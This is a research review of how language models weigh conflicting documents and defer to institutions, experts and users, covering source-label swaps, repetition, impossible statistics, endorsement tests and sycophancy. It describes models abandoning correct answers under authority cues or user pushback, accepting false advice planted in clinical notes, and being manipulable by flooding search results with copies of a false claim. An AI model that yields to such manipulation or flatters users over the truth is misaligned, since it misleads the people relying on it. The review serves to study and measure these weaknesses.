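Most of the evidence about state media comes from asking models questions without giving them any documents. But a chatbot that searches the web often has several documents in its prompt, which may contradict each other. If a model has learned to favor institutions, that should affect which document its answers follow. Researchers can test this with a finished model and some conflicting text, which costs much less than a training experiment.

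### Swapping the labels

The basic method keeps two conflicting claims fixed and changes only the names of their sources. For example, one record might list an invented person's birth year as 1961 and another as 1964. The tester credits the first record to a civil registry and the second to an anonymous social media user, asks the model for the birth year, and notes the probability it assigns to each answer. Then the tester swaps the source names and asks again. Since the claims are the same, any change in the probabilities must come from the source names.

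The tester also has to reverse the order of the records, because many models favour whichever comes first (or, in some cases, last). With made-up figures, the results might look like this:

| Labels | Probability of 1961 when that record comes first | When it comes second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| Registry says 1961, user says 1964 | 85% | 59% | 72% |
| User says 1961, registry says 1964 | 55% | 21% | 38% |

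The 85% alone overstates this model's trust in the registry, since the model already gives 1961 a probability of 70% when that record comes first and has no label. Averaging over both orders removes the effect of order. Adding the labels then raises the probability by 17 points (72 − 55), and swapping them changes it by 34 (72 − 38). Some studies report the change from adding labels and others the change from swapping them, so their numbers aren't directly comparable.

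Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, used the first kind:

preference = P(A | both sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

where A is one of the two answers and the probabilities of A and B add up to 1. A positive result means that A's source adds more support than B's does.

The researchers built 7,440 conflicts between sources about invented things, such as people, buildings and events, so that the models couldn't already know the answers. They put the claims in plain tables to keep writing style from affecting the results. The sources were also invented, and included local newspapers, government agencies, people with common American names, and usernames such as @GrantedMortal7505.

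### Governments, newspapers and individuals

Schuster and colleagues tested 13 open models from four developers, all released in 2024 or early 2025. Every model favoured a claim with a named source over one marked as having no source. Overall, governments ranked first and newspapers second, ahead of ordinary people and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual.

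The ranking doesn't depend on forcing the models to choose a claim. When the researchers added the option of saying that the question couldn't be answered, 11 of the 13 models still produced the same ranking. Seven models gave this option a probability of less than 3% even when neither claim had a source, although it was the only answer the prompt supported.

Preferring a government registry to an anonymous user is warranted trust when the model has nothing else to go on. Suppose the registry is right 95% of the time and the user 70%, their errors are independent, and exactly one of the two claims is true. The odds in favour of the registry are then

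(0.95 / 0.05) / (0.70 / 0.30) = 19 / 2.33 = 8.1 to 1

or a probability of about 89%. A model that starts at 50% should therefore move 39 points towards the registry. Even if the registry were right only 80% of the time, the model should move 13 points. In Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models in the study, naming a government source on one side and a social media user on the other moved the probability by only 3.4 points on average. By this standard, that model trusts the registry too little.

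None of the 7,440 conflicts can show that a model defers too much to official sources, because none includes good evidence for the user's claim, such as a transcript of the birth certificate. Studies in which an expert endorses an answer known to be wrong come closer to testing this. The government sources also might well keep the record in question, as a civil registry does for dates of birth. The ranking may therefore reflect relevant expertise as much as official status, and a model might not rank a transport ministry so highly on a medical question.

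Among sources of the same type, all the models favoured newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. Personal traits mattered much less, though most models slightly favoured women, older people and people with academic titles.

Asking a model which source it trusts is not a good substitute for this test. Schuster and colleagues asked each of the 13 models about 15 pairs of source types. In 139 of the 195 cases, the model stated a preference in the same direction as the one it had shown in the conflicts, but significantly stronger. In 38 cases, it stated the opposite preference.

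Invented sources avoid the associations that real names carry, but users mostly encounter real ones. In *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that models' choice of which articles to cite depended more on the news outlet than on the content. This shows which sources users are likely to see, but a model can cite an article without accepting its claims.

A label can also change an answer for reasons that have little to do with trust. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 short statements on subjects such as lockdowns and Taiwan's sovereignty. The same models then rated how much they agreed with each statement under ten descriptions of its author. Average agreement was generally above 90% when no author was named. It fell when the statements were attributed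 to "a person from China". The drop was largest in the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner, at 6 percentage points overall and 24 on international relations.

The models' explanations suggest that this happened because they judged whether a statement suited its author instead of whether it was right. DeepSeek Reasoner rated its agreement with a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China", on the grounds that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Similarly, Grok 2's agreement with a statement in favour of universal public health care fell from 95% to 0% when the author was described as American.

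These labels were nationalities, so we can learn little from the results about institutional rank. But a similar confusion could affect tests of deference to agencies. A model asked how far it agrees with a health agency's statement might instead judge whether the statement sounds like something the agency would say. This is less likely when the question is about a particular fact, such as a birth year.

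### Repeating the less credible source

The models' preference for governments was easy to reverse. Schuster and colleagues showed them one table from a government agency and two identical tables that contradicted it. When the two tables came from two social media users, every model switched to the users' claim, and the preference measure moved by 34 points on average. When both tables came from the same user, every model still switched, and the measure moved by 30 points on average. But when the researchers merged the two users' tables into one with both names at the top, the measure moved by only 6 points and the models still preferred the government's claim.

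So the models responded mainly to repeated text rather than to the number of people who supported the claim. With the error rates from the registry example, two independent users who agree have combined odds of 2.33² = 5.4 to 1. The registry's odds are 19 to 1, so the registry is still more likely to be right, by about 3.5 to 1. It would take four independent users to outweigh it (2.33⁴ is about 30). A second copy of one user's claim should not change the odds.

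This effect could easily distort a test of deference that uses documents from the web. Suppose a search returns an agency's press release, two news stories that copy it and one study that contradicts it. A model that sides with the agency might be responding to the copies rather than the agency's standing. Someone could also get a model to reject a correct official position by flooding the search results with copies of a false one. A test should therefore give each side the same number of passages of roughly the same length.

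Telling the models to assess the sources' credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same probabilities with a repeated table as the original model gave without the repetition. Combined with a prompt to consider credibility, this cut the effect of repeating an unsourced claim against a government one from 46 points to just under 10. The model also kept about 73% of its original preference for the government source. Because the method preserves whatever ranking a model starts with, it would also preserve any excessive deference to institutions.

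### Status and track records

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) told the model how often each source had been right, which the labels in the tests above don't show. The researchers wrote 500 fictional scenarios in which observers disagree about something like the location of an object. In one test, one observer had been right in 7 of 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. The researchers then swapped the two records and measured how much the model's choices changed.

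Taken at face value, the records favour the better observer by

(7/8 ÷ 1/8) / (4/8 ÷ 4/8) = 7 to 1

If nothing else distinguishes the reports, a model should therefore always choose the better observer's answer, and swapping the records should change how often it chooses a given answer by 100 percentage points. The table shows results for six of the 13 models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The last two columns come from a related test that varied the current evidence. "Clearer evidence" means the evidence fully identified the object, and "independent evidence" means the reports came from separate observations instead of a shared one.

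| Model | Identifies the better record | Effect of swapping records (points) | Effect of clearer evidence (points) | Effect of independent evidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 | 5 | 1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 | 7 | 27 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 | 12 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 | 9 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 | 9 | 70 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

All six models could say which observer had the better record, but they used this knowledge very differently. When choosing which observer to believe, Qwen3.8-27B ignored it completely and GPT-5.4 ignored it almost completely. A developer who tested only whether these models can recognise a reliable source would not learn how they behave when sources conflict.

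GPT-6 Sol showed the opposite pattern, following the source with the better record every time and hardly responding to the quality or independence of the current evidence. This could be over-deference, but these scenarios aren't enough to establish that. Odds of 7 to 1 are hard to overturn, and the weaker evidence only left out part of the object's identifier. Zhang and colleagues deliberately didn't mark either answer as correct in these unresolved cases.

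Repeating a report had less effect here than in the earlier study. It changed the choice by at most 7 points in nine of the eleven models with reported results. Of the other two, Claude Opus 4.7 moved 17 points towards the repeated claim and GPT-6 Sol moved 23 points away from it. The newer models may be better at recognising a copy, but the difference could also come from the format, since one study used tables and the other used written scenarios.

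How much a model relies on a track record also depends heavily on the prompt, so a result from a single prompt is weak evidence of a fixed habit. In Qwen3.5-27B, restating the relevant facts at the end of the prompt raised the effect of swapping the sources' track records from 1 point to 26. Arranging the same facts by source made no further difference, but adding a general rule about how to weigh evidence raised the effect to 64 points. The effect also reached about 65 points in Qwen3.6-27B, but it stayed below 1 point throughout in the smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

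*Whose Facts Win?* gives the status of its sources, and Zhang and colleagues give the track records of the observers in their scenarios. Neither study gives both, so neither compares a government agency that has a poor record with an anonymous user who has a good one. If a model identified the user's record as better and still accepted the agency's claim, that would be fairly strong evidence of over-deference.

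### Evidence that only looks rigorous

A dissenter usually offers arguments or data rather than a track record. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) provided early evidence of how models respond to arguments and data in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* They collected web passages that gave conflicting answers to questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and showed models pairs of opposing passages in both orders. A passage's win rate was how often the model gave the answer that passage supported.

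Adding scientific references or a more neutral tone to a passage did not raise its win rate, and sometimes lowered it. Making the passage more obviously relevant did raise it, even when the only change was an opening sentence saying that the text was about the question. Relevance appeared to influence the models, which included GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, more than signs of credibility did. However, the models were not given the web addresses, so the experiment tested the effect of how credible the text looked, not of who had published it.

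More recent models respond strongly to text that describes a careful method. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, ran over a million trials on six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. Each trial presented a workplace chat in which four sources gave conflicting estimates of a start-up's customer retention, the return on an advertising campaign, or the prevalence of a disease. The researchers varied how one source, an analyst, supported their figure, and measured the analyst's influence as

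influence = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (analyst's estimate − average of the others)

In one version of the disease scenario, an epidemiologist (the analyst in this case) estimates that 2% of a county is infected. The other estimates are 9% from the county health officer, 8.5% from the state's surveillance system and 8% from school nurses, which average 8.5%. If the model answers 4%, the epidemiologist's influence is (4 − 8.5) / (2 − 8.5) = 0.69, meaning the answer is 69% of the way from the others' average to the epidemiologist's estimate.

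When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, describing a suitable study with its statistics raised the analyst's influence by 0.45 on average compared with simply asserting the figure. Impressive jargon that didn't suit the task had little effect. A lone dissenter with a good study could move the models a long way, so they didn't just follow the majority or the official sources. This is some evidence against a general habit of over-deference, but it doesn't measure accuracy because the scenarios have no true answer.

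Even an unsound study made the analyst more influential. In some trials, the researchers kept the description of the method but made the statistics impossible. For the start-up, the analyst reported a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% from 2,400 accounts. The correct interval for that sample size is about 73.3% to 76.7%, nearly 60 times as wide. When the analyst was the only dissenter, impossible statistics still added about 74% as much influence as valid ones.

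Pradhan and Goley argue that the models can detect such errors but don't use this ability when combining sources. To show this, they gave the models the analyst's claim by itself and asked for a statistical review. The models criticised every claim, including the valid ones, so the researchers counted only reviews that identified the real flaw. The table compares the rate of such reviews with the analyst's share of the total influence on the estimate, averaged over different patterns of agreement among the sources. That share would be 25% if all sources had equal influence.

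| Model and subject | Finds the flaw in a separate review | Share with method only | Share with valid statistics | Share with impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, retention | 100% | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Sonnet 4.5, retention | 100% | 44% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4, retention | 100% | 45% | 62% | 46% |
| Opus 4.5, disease | 96% | 74% | 75% | 84% |
| Sonnet 4.5, disease | 97% | 76% | 84% | 88% |
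| GPT-5.4, disease | 20% | 61% | 69% | 76% |

The disease results for the two Claude models support the argument well. Both nearly always noticed in a review that the reported correlation was too high to be believable, yet they gave the analyst more weight with that figure than with a realistic one. In the retention scenario, all three models gave the impossible interval essentially no credit, but they didn't trust the analyst less than if there had been no statistics, even though an impossible result would justify less trust. In the advertising scenario, the models rarely found the flaw even in a review, so they may have failed to discount it because they didn't recognize it.

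The comparison also changes two things at once, because the review includes no other sources and its prompt explicitly asks for problems. The models' written reasoning shows that they sometimes noticed the flaw without being asked. In the retention scenario, the five models whose reasoning was visible questioned the statistics in 12 to 29% of trials. Even in those trials, they endorsed the analyst about half to three-quarters of the time.

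The analyst's method made much less difference when other sources agreed with the analyst. Some of this follows from the way the influence measure works, but the researchers found the same pattern inside Qwen3 32B. They scrambled the model's internal representation of the method description and statistics, then restored it one layer at a time to see how much the estimate recovered. The description and statistics strongly affected the estimate when the analyst was alone and had almost no effect when most of the other sources agreed. Valid and impossible statistics produced nearly identical results. A convincing-looking study therefore matters most when one source contradicts all the others, whether that source is correctly disputing an official claim or inventing data to dispute one.

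Pradhan and Goley also trained simple classifiers to read the internal activity of Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1. A classifier trained on one subject could usually tell suitable methods from unsuitable ones in another, with scores of 0.83 and 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Scores for telling valid statistics from impossible ones were 0.52 and 0.56 in the four-source chats. They were 0.87 and 0.88 when the claim appeared alone, although those two figures count a classifier that is consistently backwards as a success. The models' internal activity apparently reflects whether an analysis sounds appropriate, but it carries little information about whether the numbers are possible when other sources are present.

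Prompting the models to think critically had almost no effect. Pradhan and Goley also tried a checklist of the kinds of error to look for, and concluded that it produced blanket scepticism. That conclusion seems too harsh for the three strongest models, Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.5. The checklist reduced their trust in valid statistics, but it reduced their trust in impossible ones more. In Opus 4.5, the influence of impossible statistics fell from 0.67 to 0.28, and that of valid ones from 0.68 to 0.50. In GPT-5.4, the falls were 0.22 and 0.04. In Qwen3 and OLMo 3.1, the checklist increased trust in both kinds. In practice, users wouldn't usually know which errors to list.

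### Where these preferences come from

None of these studies varied a model's pretraining data, so they can't show that source weighting causes a preference for institutions. Schuster and colleagues hold that models learn human judgements of credibility from their training text, but they don't test this. Most of the models they studied ranked sources in the same way, although the models came from four developers with different training recipes. This suggests that the recipes share a cause, which may not be source weighting.

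Pradhan and Goley came closest to studying training, by comparing versions of OLMo 3 from four stages of post-training. The gap in influence between suitable and unsuitable methods grew from 0.44 to 0.61, but the gap between valid and impossible statistics was 0.02 after the first stage and only 0.06 after the last. The later stages therefore didn't create the weakness with statistics. The comparison didn't include the model before post-training, so the weakness could have come from pretraining or from the first stage.

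The researchers suggest that models rarely learn to check statistics because the statistics in published text are almost always consistent. If that is right, giving academic papers more weight could make models trust the language of research even more, whether it comes from an agency or its critics.

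## Testing whether a model follows an expert who is wrong

Most of the tests with conflicting documents used invented facts, so the models could rely only on the documents. The endorsement method uses questions that a model may be able to answer, such as exam questions, and adds an authority who gives the wrong answer. The evidence against the authority's answer is whatever the model has already learned or can work out, so this method tests the deference link more directly.

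### The endorsement method

Mammen and colleagues put each exam question to a model in nine prompts. One contained only the question. The other eight added a line saying that a person of a certain rank thinks the answer is, say, B. Each of four ranks endorsed the right answer in one prompt and a wrong answer in another. In medicine, the ranks ran from first-year medical student to board-certified physician. The endorsers gave no reasons and the wording was otherwise the same, so any difference in the model's answers between ranks comes from the endorser's title.

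The follow rate is the share of questions on which a model gives the endorser's answer, counted separately for right and wrong endorsements. The rate for wrong endorsements can mislead by itself, because it is sometimes reasonable to follow an expert who turns out to be wrong. Suppose a question has four options, and a model gives A a probability of 70% and the others 10% each. A physician who is right 90% of the time, and whose errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, says B. Multiplying each probability by the chance that the physician would say B if that option were right gives

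A: 0.70 × 0.033 = 0.023  
B: 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.090  
C and D: 0.10 × 0.033 = 0.003 each

B now has a probability of 0.090/0.120 = 75%, so the model should switch to B, even if A is correct. Under these assumptions, it should keep its own answer only if it was more than 90% sure, which is the physician's accuracy. A model that follows a wrong physician therefore defers too much only if it had good reason to be more than 90% sure of its own answer.

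### Rank and accuracy

The table shows results from Mammen and colleagues for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions.

| Endorser | Accuracy when the endorser is right | Accuracy when the endorser is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3% | 54.3% |
| First-year medical student | 41.6% | 52.4% |
| Third-year medical student | 49.4% | 51.0% |
| Chief medical resident | 65.9% | 45.0% |
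| Board-certified physician | 92.4% | 18.7% |

A wrong physician did far more damage than a wrong student. The wrong physician also made the model surer of its answers, most of which were now incorrect, while wrong endorsements from the lower ranks made it less sure. Oddly, the model did worse when a first-year student gave the right answer than when the student gave a wrong one, as if it were avoiding whatever the student suggested. (The paper's text describes the effect of a right answer from a first-year student as near zero, but its results table lists a fall of 12.7 percentage points.)

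Whether this is too much trust in physicians depends on how often they are right. If they are right on a share r of questions, the model's accuracy with their advice is 92.4r + 18.7(1 − r), which is higher than its 54.3% without advice when r is above about 48%. Real physicians presumably do better than that on licensing questions, so this model would gain from following their advice. It would gain more if it could detect their errors.

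The pattern was similar across eleven models and four datasets in mathematics, law and medicine, but some of the results are hard to interpret. The researchers read each answer directly from the probabilities of the option letters, so the models couldn't work through a question before answering. Without an endorsement, no model scored above 37% on the algebra questions, where guessing would give 20%. It is reasonable for a model that does this poorly on its own to follow a professor. The low scores also cast doubt on the researchers' suggestion that models are most easily swayed in mathematics.

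Some baselines seem to understate what the models know. Qwen-2.5-14B scored 52% on MedQA without an endorsement and 18 points higher when the prompt included a line in which a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer. That line can't have supplied the right answers, so it probably just helped the model answer in the required format.

### Human experts and other models

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) varied the kind of endorser and the number who agreed. They gave four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.1, yes-or-no questions with a sentence saying that one, three, five or nine people or models had given the same answer. That answer was right about half the time. The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when nine endorsers agreed on it.

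| Who endorsed the wrong answer | Reading comprehension | Multi-step reasoning | Moral judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine experts | 36.5% | 39.0% | 63.9% |
| Nine other language models | 16.0% | 15.5% | 38.7% |
| Nobody (range across the four models) | 10–12% | 4–11% | 13–38% |

On the two factual tasks, wrong advice from other models and from friends had similarly modest effects, while wrong advice from experts added roughly 25 to 35 points. Across right and wrong advice, labeling the source as an expert rather than another model multiplied the odds of agreement by about 2.7. Agreement was much higher when the advice was right, as expected, because the models usually answered correctly without advice.

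When a human expert and another language model disagreed, the models being tested kept their original answer about nine times out of ten. When they changed it, they moved towards the expert in 91% of cases on reading comprehension, 95% on multi-step reasoning and 81% on moral judgment. When a friend replaced the expert, they moved towards the friend in 40%, 38% and 28% of cases, and more often towards the other model.

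The models had no information showing that these experts were no better than chance. If each of nine experts were right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, their agreement would favor their answer by 4⁹ to 1, or about 262,000 to 1. A model would need very clear evidence to reject that answer. The reading-comprehension questions come closest to providing it, because the prompt includes the passage needed to answer them. The 36.5% there is therefore the best evidence of over-deference in this study. The moral questions provide the weakest evidence, since even the "right" answer is debatable.

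Professors and physicians are individuals, but *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) includes a test closer to the case of an institution's official position. When the researchers attributed clearly false claims to increasingly prestigious sources, all four models moved further towards the claims. The shift was one to two points on the study's stance scale when the source was the World Health Organization. But when the claims were worded in absolute terms, more prestigious sources moved the models further away, so the models didn't endorse everything attributed to the organization.

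### False advice in hospital notes

A large medical study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026 tested whether models accept false advice when it appears in the sort of document a doctor would write. Physicians inserted one invented recommendation into real hospital discharge notes. The invented advice in one note was that patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus should drink cold milk. Several models accepted this, according to *Can Medical AI Lie?*, an announcement from Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution. The researchers also used health myths from Reddit and short clinical scenarios written by physicians.

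The models accepted about 32% of the false claims, including almost 47% of those in hospital notes and 9% of those from Reddit, Reuters reported in *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). This gap is much larger than most effects of changing a source's name, but the study didn't test the same claims in both settings. Models have probably seen Reddit myths, such as the use of rectal garlic, debunked many times. An invented line about cold milk in a hospital note is less familiar, and it appeared among accurate instructions. The study therefore shows that models often accept errors in clinical documents, but not how much the documents' authority contributes.

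Comparing different wordings of the question is cleaner. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a summary on the trade site HealthManagement.org, covers ten versions of the prompt, each built around a different fallacy. Most made the models less likely to accept the false claim. An appeal to popularity cut acceptance from nearly a third to about an eighth. An appeal to authority was one of two that raised acceptance. It did so for hospital notes and the physicians' scenarios, but made no material difference for the Reddit myths.

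In the example Reuters quotes, a user claims to be a senior clinician and endorses the advice. This combines authority with pressure from the user, so the result can't be attributed to either alone.

### When the expert is the user

Authority bias and user sycophancy can produce the same wrong answer. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes calling a response sycophantic only if the user gives a cue, the model shifts towards it, and the answer gets worse as a result. By this definition, a model that follows a professor the user mentions is sycophantic only if the mention also signals what the user wants to hear.

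The comparison of sources and users by Kumar and Chopra shows how far apart the two can be. These are the changes in the share of wrong answers, compared with no endorsement, for five of their eight models:

| Model | Verified source endorses the wrong answer (points) | Expert user endorses it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | +79.6 | +0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +79.3 | +20.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | +78.1 | +15.2 |
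| GPT-5.4 | +34.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.1 | −1.4 |

A single line about a verified source overturned 87.5% of Grok 4.20's correct answers and 44.7% of GPT-5.4's, though both models would do very well on a sycophancy test that used only the user's claim.

Part of the gap comes from the wording. The user was only "pretty sure", while "verified" implies that someone had checked the answer. Kumar and Chopra also tested three open models with the same quoted claim, changing only whether it was attributed to a verified expert source or to the user. The expert source still had an advantage of 20 to 50 points. However, this comparison changes both who is speaking and how qualified they are. Separating the two would require four versions, with the claim endorsed by an expert user, a novice user, another person who is an expert, or another person who is a novice.

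*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested prompts in which a user states a wrong belief and claims to be a beginner, an intermediate or an advanced student of the subject, or in some cases a professor. Seven models of about 7 billion parameters or fewer agreed with a wrong opinion stated on its own 64% of the time on average, and the claimed level of expertise changed this by less than 5 percentage points in any model. The models agreed less when the prompt attributed the belief to "they" instead of "I". These results suggest that small models respond to the user's opinion and largely ignore the user's qualifications, whereas the rank of a third party matters a great deal.

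*It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) found that a user's claimed expertise affects how often larger models give in when the user objects to an answer. In Mistral 3.2 24B and Qwen2.5 32B, claimed expertise raised the baseline rate of giving in. In GPT-5.4, it raised only the part of the rate that grows with the model's uncertainty. GPT-5.4's behavior is closer to warranted trust, since a model should listen more to an expert when it is less sure of its own answer.

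### Newer models and reasoning

Gemini 3.1 Pro changed only 0.6% of its correct answers when a verified source endorsed a wrong one, so a capable model needn't behave like Grok 4.20. Kumar and Chopra couldn't score about 23% of Gemini's answers because of their form, but this share was the same with and without the endorsement, so evasive answers probably don't explain the result. The study's comparison of flip rates doesn't include endorsements of correct answers for the closed models, so Gemini might be good at rejecting errors, or it might ignore this kind of note altogether.

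Larger models also did better in the *Lancet Digital Health* study. Those with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% of the false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted fewer than 25%. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, from September 2026, measured how susceptible models are to signs of prestige when recommending research papers. Susceptibility ranged from 17.4% for GPT-5.4 to 49.2% for Llama 3.1. The researchers suggest that post-training reduces the bias in leading models, but these models also differ from the others in size and pretraining data.

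Mammen and colleagues report that reasoning models were about as susceptible as others to an expert's mistake, but the models had to answer immediately. The result therefore shows only that training a model to reason doesn't remove the bias when the model can't reason before answering. Bajaj and Tiganj also didn't let models reason first, allowing only a yes or a no.

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, asked small models to reason step by step. On a question about a diabetic patient who had gone without insulin, Gemma 2 9B correctly worked out that the patient's bicarbonate would be low, but then chose the option with high bicarbonate, which a physician had endorsed. In an example from *Chain-of-Models* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 considered that a Harvard professor might be wrong about a history question. It still gave up its own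 correct answer, for an option the professor hadn't suggested.

These examples show that reasoning can fail, but not how often it does. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) argues that reasoning both reduces and masks sycophancy, and something similar could well be true of authority bias. A tester could check this by running the same model on the same endorsements with reasoning on and off, and comparing how often it follows right and wrong advice.

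### Inside the model

Joswin and colleagues also looked at where in the model an expert's wrong answer replaces the right one. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can estimate which answer it would give if it stopped after each one. In three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, the switch to the physician's wrong answer was abrupt. It happened at layer 17 in Llama 3.1 and at layers 28 and 29 in Gemma 2 and Qwen3. Lower-ranking endorsers had a similar but weaker effect.

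The researchers trained simple classifiers to read the right answer from the model's internal activity on questions without an endorsement. On questions where the physician changed Gemma 2's answer, the classifiers' accuracy fell from over 90% to about 5% in the later layers. Joswin and colleagues call this the erasure of knowledge, which seems too strong. Accuracy far below chance (25%) suggests that activity which used to represent the right answer now represents the physician's. The right answer could still be present in another form, which classifiers trained only on questions without an endorsement might miss. In the diabetes example, the model clearly still had the relevant medical knowledge.

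Researchers disagree about whether models have a general "authority" signal that could be reduced. Mammen and colleagues measured the average difference in a model's activity between correct answers written in the style of a professor and in the style of a high-school student. Subtracting this difference while the model answered made it more accurate when a physician was wrong. Kumar and Chopra's version of this method reduced agreement with wrong sources from 42.7% to 5.2% in Qwen3.5, but only from 58.7% to 55.8% in Gemma 4. Joswin and colleagues found that an activity pattern taken from one question could reproduce a physician's effect on that question in 63 to 82% of cases, but a pattern averaged over questions did no better than a random pattern.

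The three studies used different models and built their patterns differently, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But a developer can't rely on one adjustment to work everywhere. Even where it works, the adjustment might also make the model ignore experts who are right, which Kumar and Chopra didn't test.

### Three possible causes

A model might follow an expert who is wrong because post-training rewarded it for being agreeable, because the prompt implied that it should use the expert's answer, or because it learned from its training text that experts are usually right. Source weighting would plausibly cause only the last of these.

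The prompt probably accounts for some of the effect. Mammen and colleagues labelled their endorsements as hints, and exam hints are normally meant to help. Users also usually have a reason for mentioning a professor's answer. This could make every endorsement more effective, but it can't explain why a physician's endorsement has more influence than a student's in otherwise identical prompts.

The best evidence on the other two causes comes from comparing base models, which have had only pretraining, with post-trained versions of the same models. Counting changed answers isn't enough for this, as Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They measure how far ahead the model's own answer is before the endorsement, and how much of that lead the endorsement removes:

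lead = log p(own answer) − log p(endorsed answer)  
push = lead before the endorsement − lead after it

The model can switch to the endorsed answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 50% and the endorsed one 20%, a lead of 0.9 (the natural log of 50/20). A push of 1.5 changes its answer. If post-training changes the probabilities to 95% and 1%, the lead becomes 4.6, and the model keeps its answer even after a push of 3. The post-trained model looks more resistant, even though the endorsement moved it twice as far.

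Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of models from five families on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Post-training made the typical lead two to twenty times as large, usually with little gain in accuracy. Every base model already ranked sources, placing a professor above a stranger who is almost always wrong. Across ten such comparisons between endorsements in each family and dataset, the base model agreed with its released version in 196 of 200 cases.

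Much of the push didn't come from authority, though. Mentioning that B was one of the options had between half and all of the effect of a professor saying that the answer was B. In base models, the professor's endorsement added about one more unit of push, which multiplies the odds of the endorsed answer by 2.7. Post-training raised this addition to between two and four units in three model families, which multiplies the odds by roughly 7 to 55, and left it about the same in models built on Llama 3.1. The ranking didn't purely reflect credibility either, since a user who insisted on an answer generally moved the models more than a professor who stated one.

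Other work also finds that sycophancy begins before post-training. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) identified the components that carry a stated opinion through a model. They were already present in the base model, and the strongest of them had more than twice the effect in the post-trained version. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which OLMo-2 began to respond to suggested answers within the first few billion tokens of pretraining.

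Post-training seems to create one form of user sycophancy, giving in when a user objects, whereas it mostly amplifies or leaves alone a ranking of sources that the model already had. Yao and colleagues let models answer and then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their correct answers, while post-trained models gave up more than half of the correct answers they had held least firmly. This began with the first stage of post-training, in which models learn from example answers.

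That is evidence that models follow wrong experts partly because they have learned to trust them, at least in models of this size (the main tests used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and asked for a single-letter answer). It doesn't show that source weighting is responsible, because all four base models presumably trained on text in which professors are right more often than strangers, and that could produce the ranking even if every document counted equally. The two measurements could help test the effect of weighting directly. If weighting makes a model absorb an agency's error, the model should already favor the wrong answer before anyone mentions the agency. If weighting makes the model trust the agency more, naming the agency should shift the model's answers more, including on questions the agency has never addressed.

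## Building a test from cases where institutions were wrong

In the endorsement tests, researchers chose the wrong answers and attributed them to a professor or a physician. A test built from real institutional errors is harder to assemble, and the tester also has to work out what someone could reasonably have believed at the time, which exam questions never require. But agencies published these claims, and a model's training text may repeat them thousands of times in leaflets and news reports.

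### Choosing the cases

For each case, the tester needs to know when the institution made the claim, what evidence against it was public on that date, how the matter was settled, and when the model's training text ends.

The World Health Organization's early denial that COVID-19 was airborne shows why the dates of evidence matter. On 28 March 2020, the WHO posted on Twitter: "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." Eleven days earlier, researchers had reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the virus stayed infectious in laboratory aerosols for at least three hours. The day after the WHO's post, the *Los Angeles Times* reported the best-known outbreak, in which one singer at a choir rehearsal in Washington State on 10 March apparently infected 52 of the 60 others. Investigators published the details in May. A test item dated 28 March can therefore include the laboratory study but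 not the choir outbreak.

The laboratory study couldn't show that people often caught the virus through the air. On that date, the best answer was probably that airborne spread was possible but unproven, and the WHO's mistake was to rule it out. A test item dated July 2020, when 239 scientists backed an appeal to health authorities to recognise airborne spread, could fairly require a model to go further. In 2021 the WHO changed its public guidance to say that people can catch the virus from particles that linger in the air.

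The wording of the question also matters. Infection-control specialists often reserved "airborne" for diseases like measles, which spread over long distances, so the WHO could have defended its claim on a narrow reading. A better question is whether someone can catch the virus from the air on the far side of a room.

The advice to delay peanuts was a different sort of mistake, made on thin evidence when there was also little evidence against it. British health authorities in 1998 and the American Academy of Pediatrics in 2000 advised that children at high risk of allergies not eat peanuts before age three. The American academy withdrew its advice in January 2008. Late that year, researchers reported that 1.85% of Jewish schoolchildren in Britain were allergic to peanuts, compared with 0.17% in Israel, where babies commonly ate peanut snacks. The British government kept its advice until August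 2009.

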